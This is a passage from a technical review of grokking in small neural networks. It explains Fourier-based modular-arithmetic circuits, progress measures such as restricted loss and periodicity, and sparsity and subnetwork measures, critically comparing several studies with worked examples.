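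$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

3. The output layer combines the results into a score for each $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

The last step needs no further multiplication of activations, because $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants that the output weights can store.

At frequency 1, addition modulo 7 represents each number as an angle, with each unit adding about 51.4°. For $3 + 5$, 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°. These angles sum to 411.4°, which is one full turn plus 51.4°. That is the angle for 1, which is $3 + 5$ modulo 7. The top row of this table gives the scores for frequency 1, and the other rows add the scores from further frequencies.

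| Frequencies | $c = 1$ (right) | $c = 0$ or 2 | $c = 3$ or 6 | $c = 4$ or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency can give the right answer the highest logit, but the margin over the next-highest shrinks as $p$ grows. The contributions from different frequencies all peak together only at the right answer, so adding them widens the margin.

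Step 2 requires multiplication, which a layer of neurons does not perform directly. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed how a network with one hidden layer can do it by squaring. Each hidden neuron adds a wave in $a$ to a wave in $b$ and squares the total:

$$\big(\cos(wa + \varphi_1) + \cos(wb + \varphi_2)\big)^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives the useful term $\cos(w(a+b) + \varphi_1 + \varphi_2)$ and several unwanted ones. If each neuron's output weights form a wave whose starting angle matches $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$, the useful terms add up across neurons. The unwanted terms keep random starting angles and largely cancel.

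Gromov could therefore write down weights for the whole network without training. This network's accuracy rises with the number of hidden neurons, because the unwanted terms cancel better. Trained networks learn similar weights but need fewer neurons for perfect accuracy, since training can adjust the angles so that these terms cancel better than they would by chance.

### The circuit in a trained transformer

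Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with 512 hidden neurons and found the same algorithm. They had trained the model with weight decay on 30% of the addition table mod 113, and it generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

Nanda and colleagues' main tool was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each frequency. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had substantial strength in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them, which the paper calls the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If we weight the five equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. With any one of them alone, the scores would be 1 and 0.998.

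The rest of the network also fitted the algorithm. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variance in activation. The matrix mapping neurons to output scores had almost exactly ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. A measure of rank would also have found ten directions, but it would not have explained why there were ten, as the algorithm does. A weighted sum of the five waves $\cos(w(a+b-c))$ explained 95% of the variance in the output scores.

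A good fit does not prove that the network depends on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the finished network.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Without the ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability, which would produce a loss of 4.73. Removing any one key frequency from the output scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. When only the predicted parts remained, the loss fell, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. The predicted parts were therefore both necessary and sufficient, which is strong evidence about the finished network.

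### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the Gini coefficient

Nanda and colleagues turned these tests into measures that they could compute at every checkpoint:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the output scores except their average and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. It is low if the waves can solve the task on their own.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can fit its training data without them, which suggests that it has memorised the answers.

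They also measured how unevenly the strength of a weight matrix is spread over frequencies, using the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality. For $n$ strengths sorted from smallest to largest, $x_1 \le \dots \le x_n$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (2i - n - 1)\,x_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i}.$$

The coefficient is 0 for four equal strengths, 0.5 for strengths of 1, 1, 1 and 9, and 0.75 if only one of the four is non-zero. Its maximum approaches 1 as the number of frequencies increases.

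The measures divided training into three phases.

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |

During circuit formation, the training loss stayed flat while the excluded loss rose, so the network increasingly relied on the waves for answers it had already memorised. The test loss dropped only during cleanup. By the start of cleanup, the network had the right structure, but the remains of the memorised solution still interfered with its answers to new examples, much like the leftover noise weights in Gning and Dohmatob's model.

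The Gini coefficient stayed roughly flat during memorisation and rose sharply only during cleanup. It is therefore a less informative measure of hidden progress than the two losses, although all three use the same Fourier transform.

Nanda and colleagues attribute cleanup to weight decay, since the wave solution has smaller weights than the memorised one. The sum of squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, and their networks did not grok without some form of regularisation. But Gromov's simpler network grokked under plain gradient descent with no regularisation, so weight decay can't have ended the plateau there. Its weight norms began to grow when grokking began.

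Both losses also can be computed only after training, because the key frequencies come from the finished network. A run that never groks may have no key frequencies, so it is unclear how to compute its restricted loss and use the run as a negative control. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when grokking will happen.

### Periodicity of single neurons

The inverse participation ratio measures how close one neuron's weights are to a single wave, without requiring a list of key frequencies. Gromov introduced it to this task from physics. For each neuron, take its weights on the numbers 0 to $p-1$, apply the Fourier transform, and let $P_f$ be the squared strength at frequency $f$. Then

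$$\text{IPR} = \frac{\sum_f P_f^2}{\left(\sum_f P_f\right)^2}.$$

This is the reciprocal of the participation ratio used earlier for singular values, applied to frequencies. A pure wave scores 1. If a neuron has squared strengths of 4 at one frequency, 1 at another and 0 elsewhere, it scores 17/25 = 0.68. A flat spectrum over 48 frequencies scores about 0.02, and random weights score about 0.04 because their spectrum is uneven by chance.

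The standard Fourier transform lists each frequency twice, at $f$ and $p-f$. Counting the two entries separately would give a pure wave a score of 0.5, so scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same convention.

Gromov averaged the ratio over all neurons in a network trained with AdamW. The average rose slowly from the start of training and faster at grokking. It continued to rise quickly after test accuracy reached 100%, and levelled off somewhat below the value for the handwritten solution. Periodicity therefore increases somewhat before grokking, but much of the change comes later, as Truong found for effective rank. Two networks with perfect test accuracy can have quite different scores if one has trained for longer.

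A periodic neuron may not favour any single answer, so a measure of class selectivity could miss its role. For example, a neuron whose activation varies at frequency 14 peaks at answers all around the cycle.

### Periodic neurons generalise and the others memorise

An average also doesn't show whether a network contains two kinds of neuron. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, looked for two kinds by giving some training examples random labels, which no rule can predict. They trained a network with 500 hidden neurons, which square their inputs, on addition mod 97. The training data was half of the addition table, with 35% of the training labels wrong.

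Without regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the training and the test set. It had both memorised the wrong answers and learned the rule. For each neuron, Doshi and colleagues computed the inverse participation ratio of its weights from the first number, from the second number and to the answers, then averaged the three. The distribution of these averages had two peaks, one for periodic neurons and one for non-periodic neurons.

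To test what each group does, they removed neurons one at a time:

- **Starting with the least periodic**, accuracy on the wrongly labelled examples fell steadily, while accuracy on the test set and on correctly labelled training examples stayed high.
- **Starting with the most periodic**, test accuracy fell, while the network kept its memorised wrong answers.

Removing each group separately is better evidence than removing only one, because the result of a single removal could mean that those neurons were more important to everything the network did. Here each group matters for a different ability. But the periodic neurons compute the sum together, so no single one of them contains the rule.

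Regularising the network with weight decay or dropout turned most of its non-periodic neurons into periodic ones. With enough of either, the network stopped memorising and gave the true answer even for wrongly labelled training examples. Its test accuracy was then 100%, but its training accuracy was only about 65%, because true answers to wrongly labelled examples are scored as mistakes.

Batch normalisation also stopped the network from memorising in some settings, but the distribution of the ratio barely changed. The non-periodic neurons remained, and the network learned to scale down their outputs. The ratio does not measure how much the network uses each neuron, so a researcher who looked only at the ratio would have concluded that the network was still memorising.

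The ratio also does not depend on the overall size of the weights, so it stays the same if they all shrink in proportion. With very strong weight decay, networks first generalised and then fell to chance accuracy on both training and test data as their weights shrank towards zero.

Doshi and colleagues found a similar link between weight decay and periodic input weights in one-layer transformers and deeper ReLU networks. In these networks, however, dropout mostly prevented both memorisation and generalisation, while batch normalisation allowed the two to coexist.

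### Does the circuit form before generalisation?

In Nanda and colleagues' run, the circuit developed over about 8,000 epochs before the test loss fell. Later studies have made it less clear that such a lead is typical or meaningful.

*Circuit synchronisation* measures how many neurons share a frequency. *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* reported that synchronisation on modular addition reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking, and called it a causal precursor. A revised version, Sivasankar (2026), *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, withdraws the causal and predictive claims. The original intervention changed weight decay rather than changing synchronisation directly, and the significance test was faulty. The revision omits the modular addition results.

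The revised measure takes each neuron's average activation for every possible answer and finds the strongest frequency in that list. If $s$ is the share of neurons with the most common strongest frequency and there are $R$ frequencies, synchronisation is

$$\frac{s - 1/R}{1 - 1/R}.$$

With 48 frequencies, the threshold of 0.5 means that about 51% of the neurons agree.

The new experiments used multiplication, for which the order in which the numbers are listed matters. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Multiplying two numbers is the same as adding their positions in this list, counting from 0. For example, 2 and 6 are at positions 2 and 3, and their product leaves a remainder of 5, which is at position 5 ($3^2 \times 3^3 = 3^5$). With the numbers in this order, multiplication becomes addition modulo $p-1$, and the same wave algorithm can solve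 it.

Sivasankar applied the measure to the same activations in both orders, with 20 networks for each modulus. The table shows the average time at which synchronisation passed 0.5 and stayed there for 500 steps, leaving out networks in which this never happened.

| Modulus | Order of powers | Ordinary order |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 1,960 steps before grokking | 2,311 steps after |
| 97 | 1,237 steps before | 1,327 steps after |
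| 113 | 405 steps before | 2,306 steps after |

Whether the measure leads or lags thus depends on the order in which the researcher lists the answers. Part of the difference comes from the fixed threshold, because even untrained networks score higher in the order of powers. Sivasankar therefore also required an equal rise above the untrained level in each order. The measure still reached that rise first in the order of powers in at least 16 of the 20 networks for every modulus.

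A measure that changes before grokking is weak evidence on that basis alone. Sivasankar trained 180 networks on multiplication and other group tasks, and in all 179 that grokked, memorisation also came before grokking, by a larger average margin than synchronisation did. Anything that changes while a network fits its training set will change before grokking. The time of synchronisation was also a poor predictor of when a network would grok, with a rank correlation of only 0.18. Since just one network failed to grok, these runs can't show how often the measure would falsely predict grokking.

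Sivasankar also measured only one layer. In an earlier run on modular addition, removing that layer lowered accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, while removing any other component lowered it by at least 88. The synchronised neurons may therefore accompany the main computation without performing most of it.

Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested restricted and excluded loss on a different task, in which the network determines whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The correct answers form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid. They split the network's outputs into a checkerboard part and a remainder. Restricted loss keeps the checkerboard part and the average output, while excluded loss removes the checkerboard part.

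In four runs, restricted loss on test examples began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss did, after a plateau of thousands of epochs. Excluded loss on the training examples kept falling through the plateau and rose only near generalisation. The strength of the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer also stayed near zero until then. On this task, the measures gave almost no warning of generalisation, even though the researchers knew the rule exactly.

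The size of the lead may partly reflect the choice of runs. Lin and Wang kept only networks that took at least 5,000 epochs to go from fitting the training data to 60% test accuracy and then improved quickly. Of 1,000 networks, 105 met all their criteria. This selection could favour networks in which the rule forms late.

Raising or lowering weight decay for 500 epochs and then restoring it revealed an earlier sign of change. Early in the plateau, the size of the change in weight decay had no consistent effect on when the network generalised. From about 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, larger increases brought generalisation forward by more, and larger decreases delayed it by more. The network was therefore changing in a way that restricted loss did not detect. But this test can't serve as a forecast, because its effect is known only once each altered run has generalised.

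### Extending the measures to other operations

The main objection to these measures is that researchers need to know the network's solution before they can use them. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that its measures apply only to small networks on one task.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends Gromov's handwritten solution, with small adjustments, to sums of several numbers and, by listing the numbers as successive powers of a single number, to multiplication. In trained networks, the average inverse participation ratio rose steadily through grokking on both tasks. The handwritten solution becomes impractical for longer sums because the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the number of terms.

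In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid deriving a new solution for each operation. They kept the numbers in their ordinary order and computed two quantities from a weight matrix. Let $\mu_k$ and $\nu_k$ be the strengths of the cosine and sine at frequency $k$, for $m$ frequencies.

- **Fourier frequency density** is the share of the $2m$ strengths that exceed half of the largest cosine or sine strength, respectively. If five of 48 frequencies have both a strong cosine and a strong sine, the density is 10/96, or about 0.10.
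- **Fourier coefficient ratio** measures whether cosines and sines are balanced:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \min\left(\frac{\mu_k}{\nu_k}, \frac{\nu_k}{\mu_k}\right).$$

Equal strengths give 1, and a cosine four times as strong as the sine gives 0.25.

In one-layer transformers trained on operations mod 97, one or both quantities fell as test accuracy rose, depending on the operation. Density fell for addition, which uses a few frequencies, and the ratio fell for multiplication, where the network seemed to use every frequency, mostly through cosines. Subtraction had an embedding much like that of addition but a different pattern in its output weights, so the measurements also depended on the choice of layer.

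The pattern for multiplication probably results from using the ordinary order of the numbers. A single wave in the order of powers spreads over all the frequencies when the numbers return to their ordinary order, so a simple solution can look dense and complicated. The wave also takes either equal or opposite values at $n$ and $p-n$, so in the ordinary order it consists entirely of cosines or entirely of sines. Furuta and colleagues' ratio can detect a change without the reordering, but it does not reveal the simpler description.

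Polynomials mark a clearer limit. Furuta and colleagues found mixtures of the patterns for addition and multiplication in expressions such as $ab+b$, but no clear pattern in polynomials that do not factorise and that the network failed to learn. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* offers a hypothesis about which ones networks can learn. It predicts perfect test accuracy for functions of the form

$$h\big(g_1(a) + g_2(b)\big) \bmod p,$$

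where $g_1$, $g_2$ and $h$ each take a single number. This covers $a^2+b^2$ and $(a+b)^2$, as well as multiplication, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ giving positions in the order of powers. The experiments agree with the hypothesis, but nobody has proved it. Gromov's network never exceeded 1% test accuracy on $a^3+ab^2+b$, even with 90% of the table as training data.

Networks can represent such functions. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* builds networks for arbitrary polynomials by joining handwritten parts for multiplication and addition, but ordinary training does not find these solutions. Known-circuit measures therefore work best on the tasks that networks learn through one addition of transformed inputs, which is a narrow family even within modular arithmetic.

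### What knowing the algorithm adds

A general measure can sometimes track the Fourier structure even though its definition doesn't refer to it. In transformers trained by Truong and colleagues, the entropy of the activations fell as the representation became more aligned with the Fourier solution. Before grokking, the correlation between entropy and alignment averaged −0.82 across five runs.

Entropy can't show which structure the activations have formed, though. It collapsed in the transformers and also in MLPs that didn't grok, but Fourier alignment in those MLPs was only about 0.05 at the end of training. The Fourier measure showed that only the transformers had formed the structure that solves addition.

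Even strong periodicity does not show which algorithm a network uses, so a high inverse participation ratio or Gini coefficient in the embedding is not enough to identify it. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Furuta and colleagues, found that networks without attention can solve modular addition with an algorithm that does not rely on the trigonometric identities. To tell such solutions apart, researchers have to check how the later layers combine the waves and whether removing the waves has the predicted effect, as Nanda and colleagues did.

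## Sparse activity, dead neurons and the size of the working subnetwork

A network that computes a rule may need only a few of its neurons, while one that stores examples may use most of them. Unlike the Fourier measures, a count of the neurons that take part requires no knowledge of the rule. On sparse parity, this count drops sharply when the network groks. On other tasks, however, networks have generalised both with most of their neurons silent on a typical input and with most of them active.

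### Measuring sparsity on a small table

Suppose that four hidden neurons have these activations on three inputs.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input B | 5 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0 |
| Input C | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most measures of sparsity need a cutoff, at or below which an activation counts as silent. Here the cutoff is 0.0001.

- **Activation sparsity** is the share of silent entries in the whole table: 8 of 12, or 0.67.
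- **Lifetime sparsity** is the share of inputs on which one neuron is silent. It is 1/3 for neurons 1 and 2, and 1 for neurons 3 and 4. The average over neurons is again 0.67, because it counts the same silent entries.
- **Dead-neuron fraction** is the share of neurons that respond to no input at all. Neurons 3 and 4 never exceed the cutoff, so the fraction is 0.5.
- **Hoyer sparsity** measures how unevenly activity is spread over the $n$ neurons for one input, and needs no cutoff:

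$$\frac{\sqrt{n} - \|h\|_1 / \|h\|_2}{\sqrt{n} - 1}.$$

Here $h$ is one row of the table, $\|h\|_1$ the sum of its absolute values and $\|h\|_2$ its Euclidean norm. The result is 0 if all neurons are equally active and 1 if only one is active. For input A it is (2 − 7/5)/(2 − 1) = 0.6. Inputs B and C both score about 1, so the average is 0.87.

A cutoff a thousand times lower turns neuron 3 into an active neuron.

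| Measure | Cutoff 0.0001 | Cutoff 0.0000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Dead-neuron fraction | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average Hoyer sparsity | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Leon uses the higher cutoff for sparse parity and the lower one for noisy XOR, so the sparsity values for the two tasks are not strictly comparable. Leon counts a neuron as dead if its total average activity is below a much lower cutoff, $10^{-12}$, so a neuron can have a lifetime sparsity of 1 without being dead.

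Hoyer sparsity does not depend on a cutoff, but like the weight norm, it can change when a neuron is rescaled in a way that leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, such a rescaling that makes neuron 1's activations ten times larger raises the Hoyer sparsity of input A from 0.6 to 0.88.

The number of dead neurons also depends on how many inputs the researcher tries, since each new input is another chance for a neuron to respond. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) counts a neuron as dead only if it stays at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens (words or word fragments). Over 30% of neurons were dead by this test when the model was trained with the paper's recommended penalty on activity, but there was no evident harm to the model's performance, so dead neurons are not necessarily a sign of a problem.

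### From a dense network to a handful of neurons

A neuron can be active without affecting any prediction. The effective sparsity of Merrill and colleagues avoids this problem by counting only the neurons needed to reproduce the full network's predictions, which they call the active subnetwork. A smaller set of neurons fails the test if it changes even one prediction on the chosen inputs. The measure ranks neurons by their incoming weights alone, so a neuron with large incoming weights but almost no influence on the output would rank too high. Weight decay limits this error because it favours incoming and outgoing weights of similar size.

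On sparse parity, the active subnetwork shrank by orders of magnitude as the test loss fell. Merrill and colleagues could calculate its size from training examples alone, so it indicates generalisation without held-out data, but it did not predict the fall in test loss in advance.

The 6 or 8 neurons that made up the small subnetwork at the end of training had about the same average weight norm as the other neurons until shortly before grokking. Their norm then grew rapidly, while the norms of most other neurons shrank towards zero. The neurons that had dominated during memorisation grew slightly at first and then died out. At the transition, the small subnetwork became able to reproduce the whole network's test predictions by itself, and the remaining neurons became worse at reproducing them. The pattern was similar when weight decay was ten times weaker, and when the label was the product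 of four signs instead of three.

Growing weights make a network sparser because a few large contributions can determine the sign of the output. If one neuron contributes 10 and a hundred others contribute at most 0.01 each, the others can't change the prediction, even though all of them are active.

Merrill and colleagues interpret these results as a competition between a dense subnetwork that memorises and a sparse one that generalises, and they think the growth in norm probably causes the switch. They did not test this by preventing the growth. They also identified the important neurons only after training, so their method cannot forecast grokking. *Two Speeds of Learning* objects that the measure has no basis in a theory of how networks learn, and so does not explain why generalisation is delayed.

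The working subnetwork can also shrink well after the network generalises. *MINAR* (2026) studies networks trained to carry out algorithms. In one case, a compact circuit emerged early in training, but its smallest version appeared only around epoch 18,000. The paper concludes that regularisation was trimming a network that already generalised. Truong similarly found that effective rank kept falling after grokking.

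### Which connections remain

If sparsity itself produced generalisation, any sufficiently sparse network should grok sooner. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) tested this in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, mainly on addition mod 67. They trained a network, removed the connections with the smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their starting values and trained again. The list of connections to keep is called a mask.

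The new network's training and test accuracy rose almost together when the mask was taken after the first network had generalised. Removing 70% of the connections shortened the delay between the two rises most, and removing 90% prevented generalisation. New networks did not fully generalise when their masks were taken before the first network had fully generalised.

Minegishi and colleagues then tested whether weight norm or sparsity alone could explain the pruned network's faster generalisation. Unpruned networks that started with the same weight norm did not generalise as fast as the pruned network, and neither did networks made equally sparse by three standard methods that choose connections before training. These sparse networks did worse than the unpruned network, and in some cases worse than networks with randomly removed connections, so sparsity alone does not explain the faster generalisation.

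They conclude that the choice of connections matters. This is reasonable, but a mask from a trained network also carries information about the solution that network found, so it is unsurprising that a second network learns faster when starting from it.

To follow the choice of connections during training, they compared masks taken 2,000 epochs apart, using the Jaccard distance:

$$1 - \frac{\text{number of connections in both masks}}{\text{number of connections in either mask}}.$$

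If one mask keeps connections 1 to 4 and the next keeps connections 3 to 6, they share two of the six connections used by either, and the distance between them is 0.67. A measure of sparsity would show no change, because both masks keep four connections. On modular addition, the distance peaked between epochs 16,000 and 20,000, when test accuracy was changing most. A similar match appeared on sparse parity. Minegishi and colleagues take this to mean that structural change drives generalisation, but the shared timing does not establish which change causes the other.

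A further, more direct experiment started from a network that had memorised its training set, froze the weights and trained only the choice of which weights to keep. The table compares the test accuracy of this method, ordinary training with weight decay, and the two combined.

| Method | Epoch 600 | Epoch 1,000 | Epoch 1,400 | Epoch 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 53% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
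| Selection only, weights frozen | 68% | 80% | 84% | 92% |
| Both | 82% | 96% | 99% | 100% |

A memorising network thus already contains a subnetwork that generalises fairly well. But the procedure uses the training examples to find this subnetwork, so it is another form of learning as well as a way to remove excess weights. It was also faster than weight decay at first, but slower afterwards.

### Do inactive neurons become more or less common?

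Studies disagree about how activation sparsity changes during training. In Golechha's runs on MNIST, the share of activations below a threshold levelled off just before test accuracy began to rise, whether the weight norm was falling or growing. Golechha does not state the threshold, and describes the plateau as consistent with earlier work, but the cited results conflict. Li and colleagues found sparse layers in networks that generalise well, while Huesmann and colleagues saw sparsity increase just before the test loss got worse. A plateau is also a weak signal. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* reports that, on the same task, sparsity kept rising while generalisation collapsed late in training.

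*Tracing the Path to Grokking* (Salah and Yevick, 2025) is inconsistent about how the share of inactive neurons changes in a network with 256 hidden neurons trained on addition mod 53. The abstract and conclusion state that the share decreases as the network generalises, but the introduction suggests using an increase in inactive neurons to predict grokking. The section that presents the measurements describes a rapid fall in the share during memorisation, followed by a rise.

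The description in the results section is the most specific, and it is plausible. Memorising many examples may activate neurons that were silent at first, and weight decay can later switch off those that are no longer useful. In that case, whether sparsity rises or falls depends on the starting point of the comparison, since sparsity at the end of training might be above its minimum but still below its initial value. Salah and Yevick also found that stronger weight decay made both the sparsity minimum and grokking occur earlier. The minimum might therefore be a useful marker of grokking, but weight decay could be affecting the timing of each independently.

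In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) found a clearer increase in sparsity on a task from physics. The network was trained to sort 8 × 8 grids of spins, each pointing up or down, into four energy ranges. A grid's energy depends on how many neighbouring spins agree. The network had four hidden layers of 48 neurons, and its starting weights were seven times their usual size. As it grokked, between epochs 10,000 and 17,000, many neurons became inactive and many weights approached zero, especially in the deeper layers. Test accuracy eventually reached about 83%, but it stayed at about 55% without weight decay.

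Sparsity here is the share of weights smaller than 0.01. Weight decay shrinks weights, so it can push more of them below this fixed limit even if their relative sizes stay the same. The comparison network, whose sparsity did not change, had no weight decay and ordinary starting weights, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two settings.

The experiments with dropout are more informative. With a dropout rate of about 5% or more, training and test accuracy rose at about the same time, while the number of neurons with significant weights stayed roughly constant. Networks can therefore learn this task without becoming sparser, and the increase in sparsity may be specific to training runs where test accuracy rises long after training accuracy.

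### Switching seven mechanisms on and off

Leon ran the largest set of comparisons. Each network had one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and up to seven mechanisms inspired by the brain. Two of them proved most important:

- **Homeostasis** adjusts each neuron's threshold, the amount of input it needs before it responds. The threshold rises if the neuron is active on more than 12% of a batch of examples and falls if it is active on less.
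- **Structural plasticity** uses only a set share of the input connections, those with the largest weights, and periodically updates the choice.

Three other mechanisms use the current input to rescale the input values (input gating), rescale the neurons' responses (gain modulation) or shift their thresholds (threshold modulation). Lateral inhibition makes each neuron less active when the others are more active, and activation decorrelation penalises neurons that respond alike. Leon tested the full set, the set with one or two mechanisms removed, each mechanism alone, each pair alone, and a baseline with none. This gave 58 configurations, each run 20 times.

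On sparse parity, the baseline fitted its training data at epoch 70 and reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 137. The network reached perfect test accuracy at epoch 69 with homeostasis alone, epoch 43 with structural plasticity alone (with 35% of connections in use), epoch 22 with both, and epoch 18 with all seven mechanisms. The fastest and slowest configurations also had very different hidden layers.

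| Average after training | Fastest 15 configurations | Slowest 15 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation sparsity | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Hoyer sparsity | 0.996 | 0.80 |
| Dead neurons | 71% | Almost none |
| Effective rank, as a share of its maximum | 0.009 | 0.089 |

The table can't separate the effect of sparsity on generalisation speed from the effects of two mechanisms. All fifteen of the fastest configurations include both homeostasis and structural plasticity, and none of the slowest include either. At least one of these mechanisms sets sparsity directly, and a target activity of 12% corresponds to a sparsity of 0.88, exactly the average in the fast group. The mechanisms could speed up generalisation in some other way and change sparsity as a side effect.

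Individual configurations show that sparsity does not determine speed.

| Mechanisms in use | Activation sparsity | Dead neurons | Active subnetwork | Epoch of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except inhibition and decorrelation | 0.86 | 83% | 7 | 17 |
| All except homeostasis and decorrelation | 0.75 | 27% | 7 | 35 |
| All except homeostasis and gain modulation | 0.85 | 29% | 24 | 36 |
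| Only homeostasis and gain modulation | 0.87 | 61% | 7 | 66 |

The networks in the top and bottom rows have almost the same sparsity and the same size of active subnetwork, but one takes about four times as long to generalise.

The high sparsity in the top row comes mostly from dead neurons. There, 83.3% of neurons have a lifetime sparsity of 1, meaning they are silent on every input, and the overall average is 0.863. The remaining 16.7% must therefore average (0.863 − 0.833)/0.167, or about 0.18, so they are active on roughly 82% of inputs. The network uses largely the same small group of neurons for all inputs, rather than a different group for each.

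The high number of dead neurons is surprising, because homeostasis lowers the threshold of a silent neuron until it responds again. The timing of the measurement may explain part of this. If weight decay has shrunk a neuron's weights almost to zero, only its threshold determines whether it is active. Under Leon's update rule, the threshold falls by 0.0012 after each batch on which the neuron is silent and rises by 0.0088 after each batch on which it is always active. Such a neuron would be silent about 88% of the time, so a single measurement would usually count it as dead. Measuring at several checkpoints would show whether this happens.

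Almost no neurons in the slow group are dead, but they are not all necessarily useful. A neuron with a tiny activation can exceed the cutoff of $10^{-12}$, and so not count as dead, yet have no effect on the network's answer. Merrill and colleagues used the same task, hidden-layer size and strength of weight decay without any of these mechanisms, and 6 or 8 neurons were enough to reproduce their networks' predictions.

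On noisy XOR with all input connections in use, the baseline fitted its training data but had not generalised when training ended at step 5,000. Every configuration that reached perfect test accuracy included homeostasis, which was sufficient on its own. The successful networks were sparse, with an activation sparsity of 0.82 in the full model against 0.20 in the failed baseline, but they had no dead neurons. Their sparsity comes from neurons that each respond to only some inputs. A network can therefore have the same overall sparsity as one trained on parity but be organised quite differently.

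Leon also measured centroid separation by applying the between-class to within-class ratio from *ILDR* to the four clusters. The ratio was 28.8 in the full model and 2.0 in the baseline, which suggests that good separation accompanies generalisation.

This pattern disappeared when the experiment was repeated with only 35% of the input connections present. All twelve configurations without homeostasis now reached 90% test accuracy, and seven reached 100%, while none had reached 90% with all connections. The seventeen configurations with homeostasis all reached 90% accuracy sooner with the sparser connections, but sixteen of them took longer to reach 100%.

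| Connections in use | Mechanisms | Activation sparsity | Centroid separation | Step of perfect test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 0.20 | 2.0 | Never |
| 100% | All | 0.82 | 28.8 | 2,310 |
| 35% | All except gain modulation and decorrelation | 0.86 | 0.5 | 2,353 |
| 35% | All except homeostasis and inhibition | 0.26 | 23.8 | 4,122 |

The network in the third row generalises even though its clusters are less separated than those in the failed baseline, and the network in the last row generalises with about three quarters of its neurons active on a typical input. Generalisation on this task therefore requires neither high centroid separation nor high sparsity.

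A network can classify accurately with a separation of only 0.5, because the ratio adds up the spread in every direction, including directions that the output layer can ignore. Suppose two cluster centres are 7 apart along one direction and examples vary with a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions. The ratio is 49/100, or about 0.5, yet a boundary halfway between the centres misclassifies only about 0.02% of normally distributed examples. The network in the third row also spreads its activity over many directions, with an effective rank at 72% of its maximum.

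All these values are averages for different configurations after training, so they do not show whether sparsity changes before or after test accuracy within a run. The average step at which test accuracy becomes perfect includes only the runs that reached it, so a configuration in which few runs succeed can still appear to learn quickly. The results may also depend on the optimiser. Leon used plain gradient descent, either in small batches or on the full training set, and a few tests with Adam generally gave worse performance and different timing.

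### What a count of neurons reveals

Merrill and colleagues give constructions for the product of three signs that show why the number of working neurons does not identify a computation. In the eight-neuron version, the neuron for the pattern of three +1 signs can compute $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$, which is positive only for that pattern.

The version with four neurons never identifies a pattern. It uses only the sum of the signs, $X = x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, and outputs

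$$1 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(X-1) - \text{ReLU}(X+1) - \text{ReLU}(-X-1),$$

where one neuron supplies the constant 1. For sums of 3, 1, −1 and −3, the output is 1, −1, 1 and −1, which is the correct product each time. The two networks give the same answers with different numbers of neurons and different methods.

Networks with the same number of working neurons can also give different answers. If we connect the eight neurons to the fourth, fifth and sixth signs instead of the first three, they respond just as often to random strings. The expected activation sparsity, Hoyer sparsity and number of dead neurons stay the same, and the eight neurons still reproduce the network's predictions. But the network's test accuracy falls to 50%, because it now multiplies the wrong signs.

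## Selectivity of single neurons and the effect of removing them

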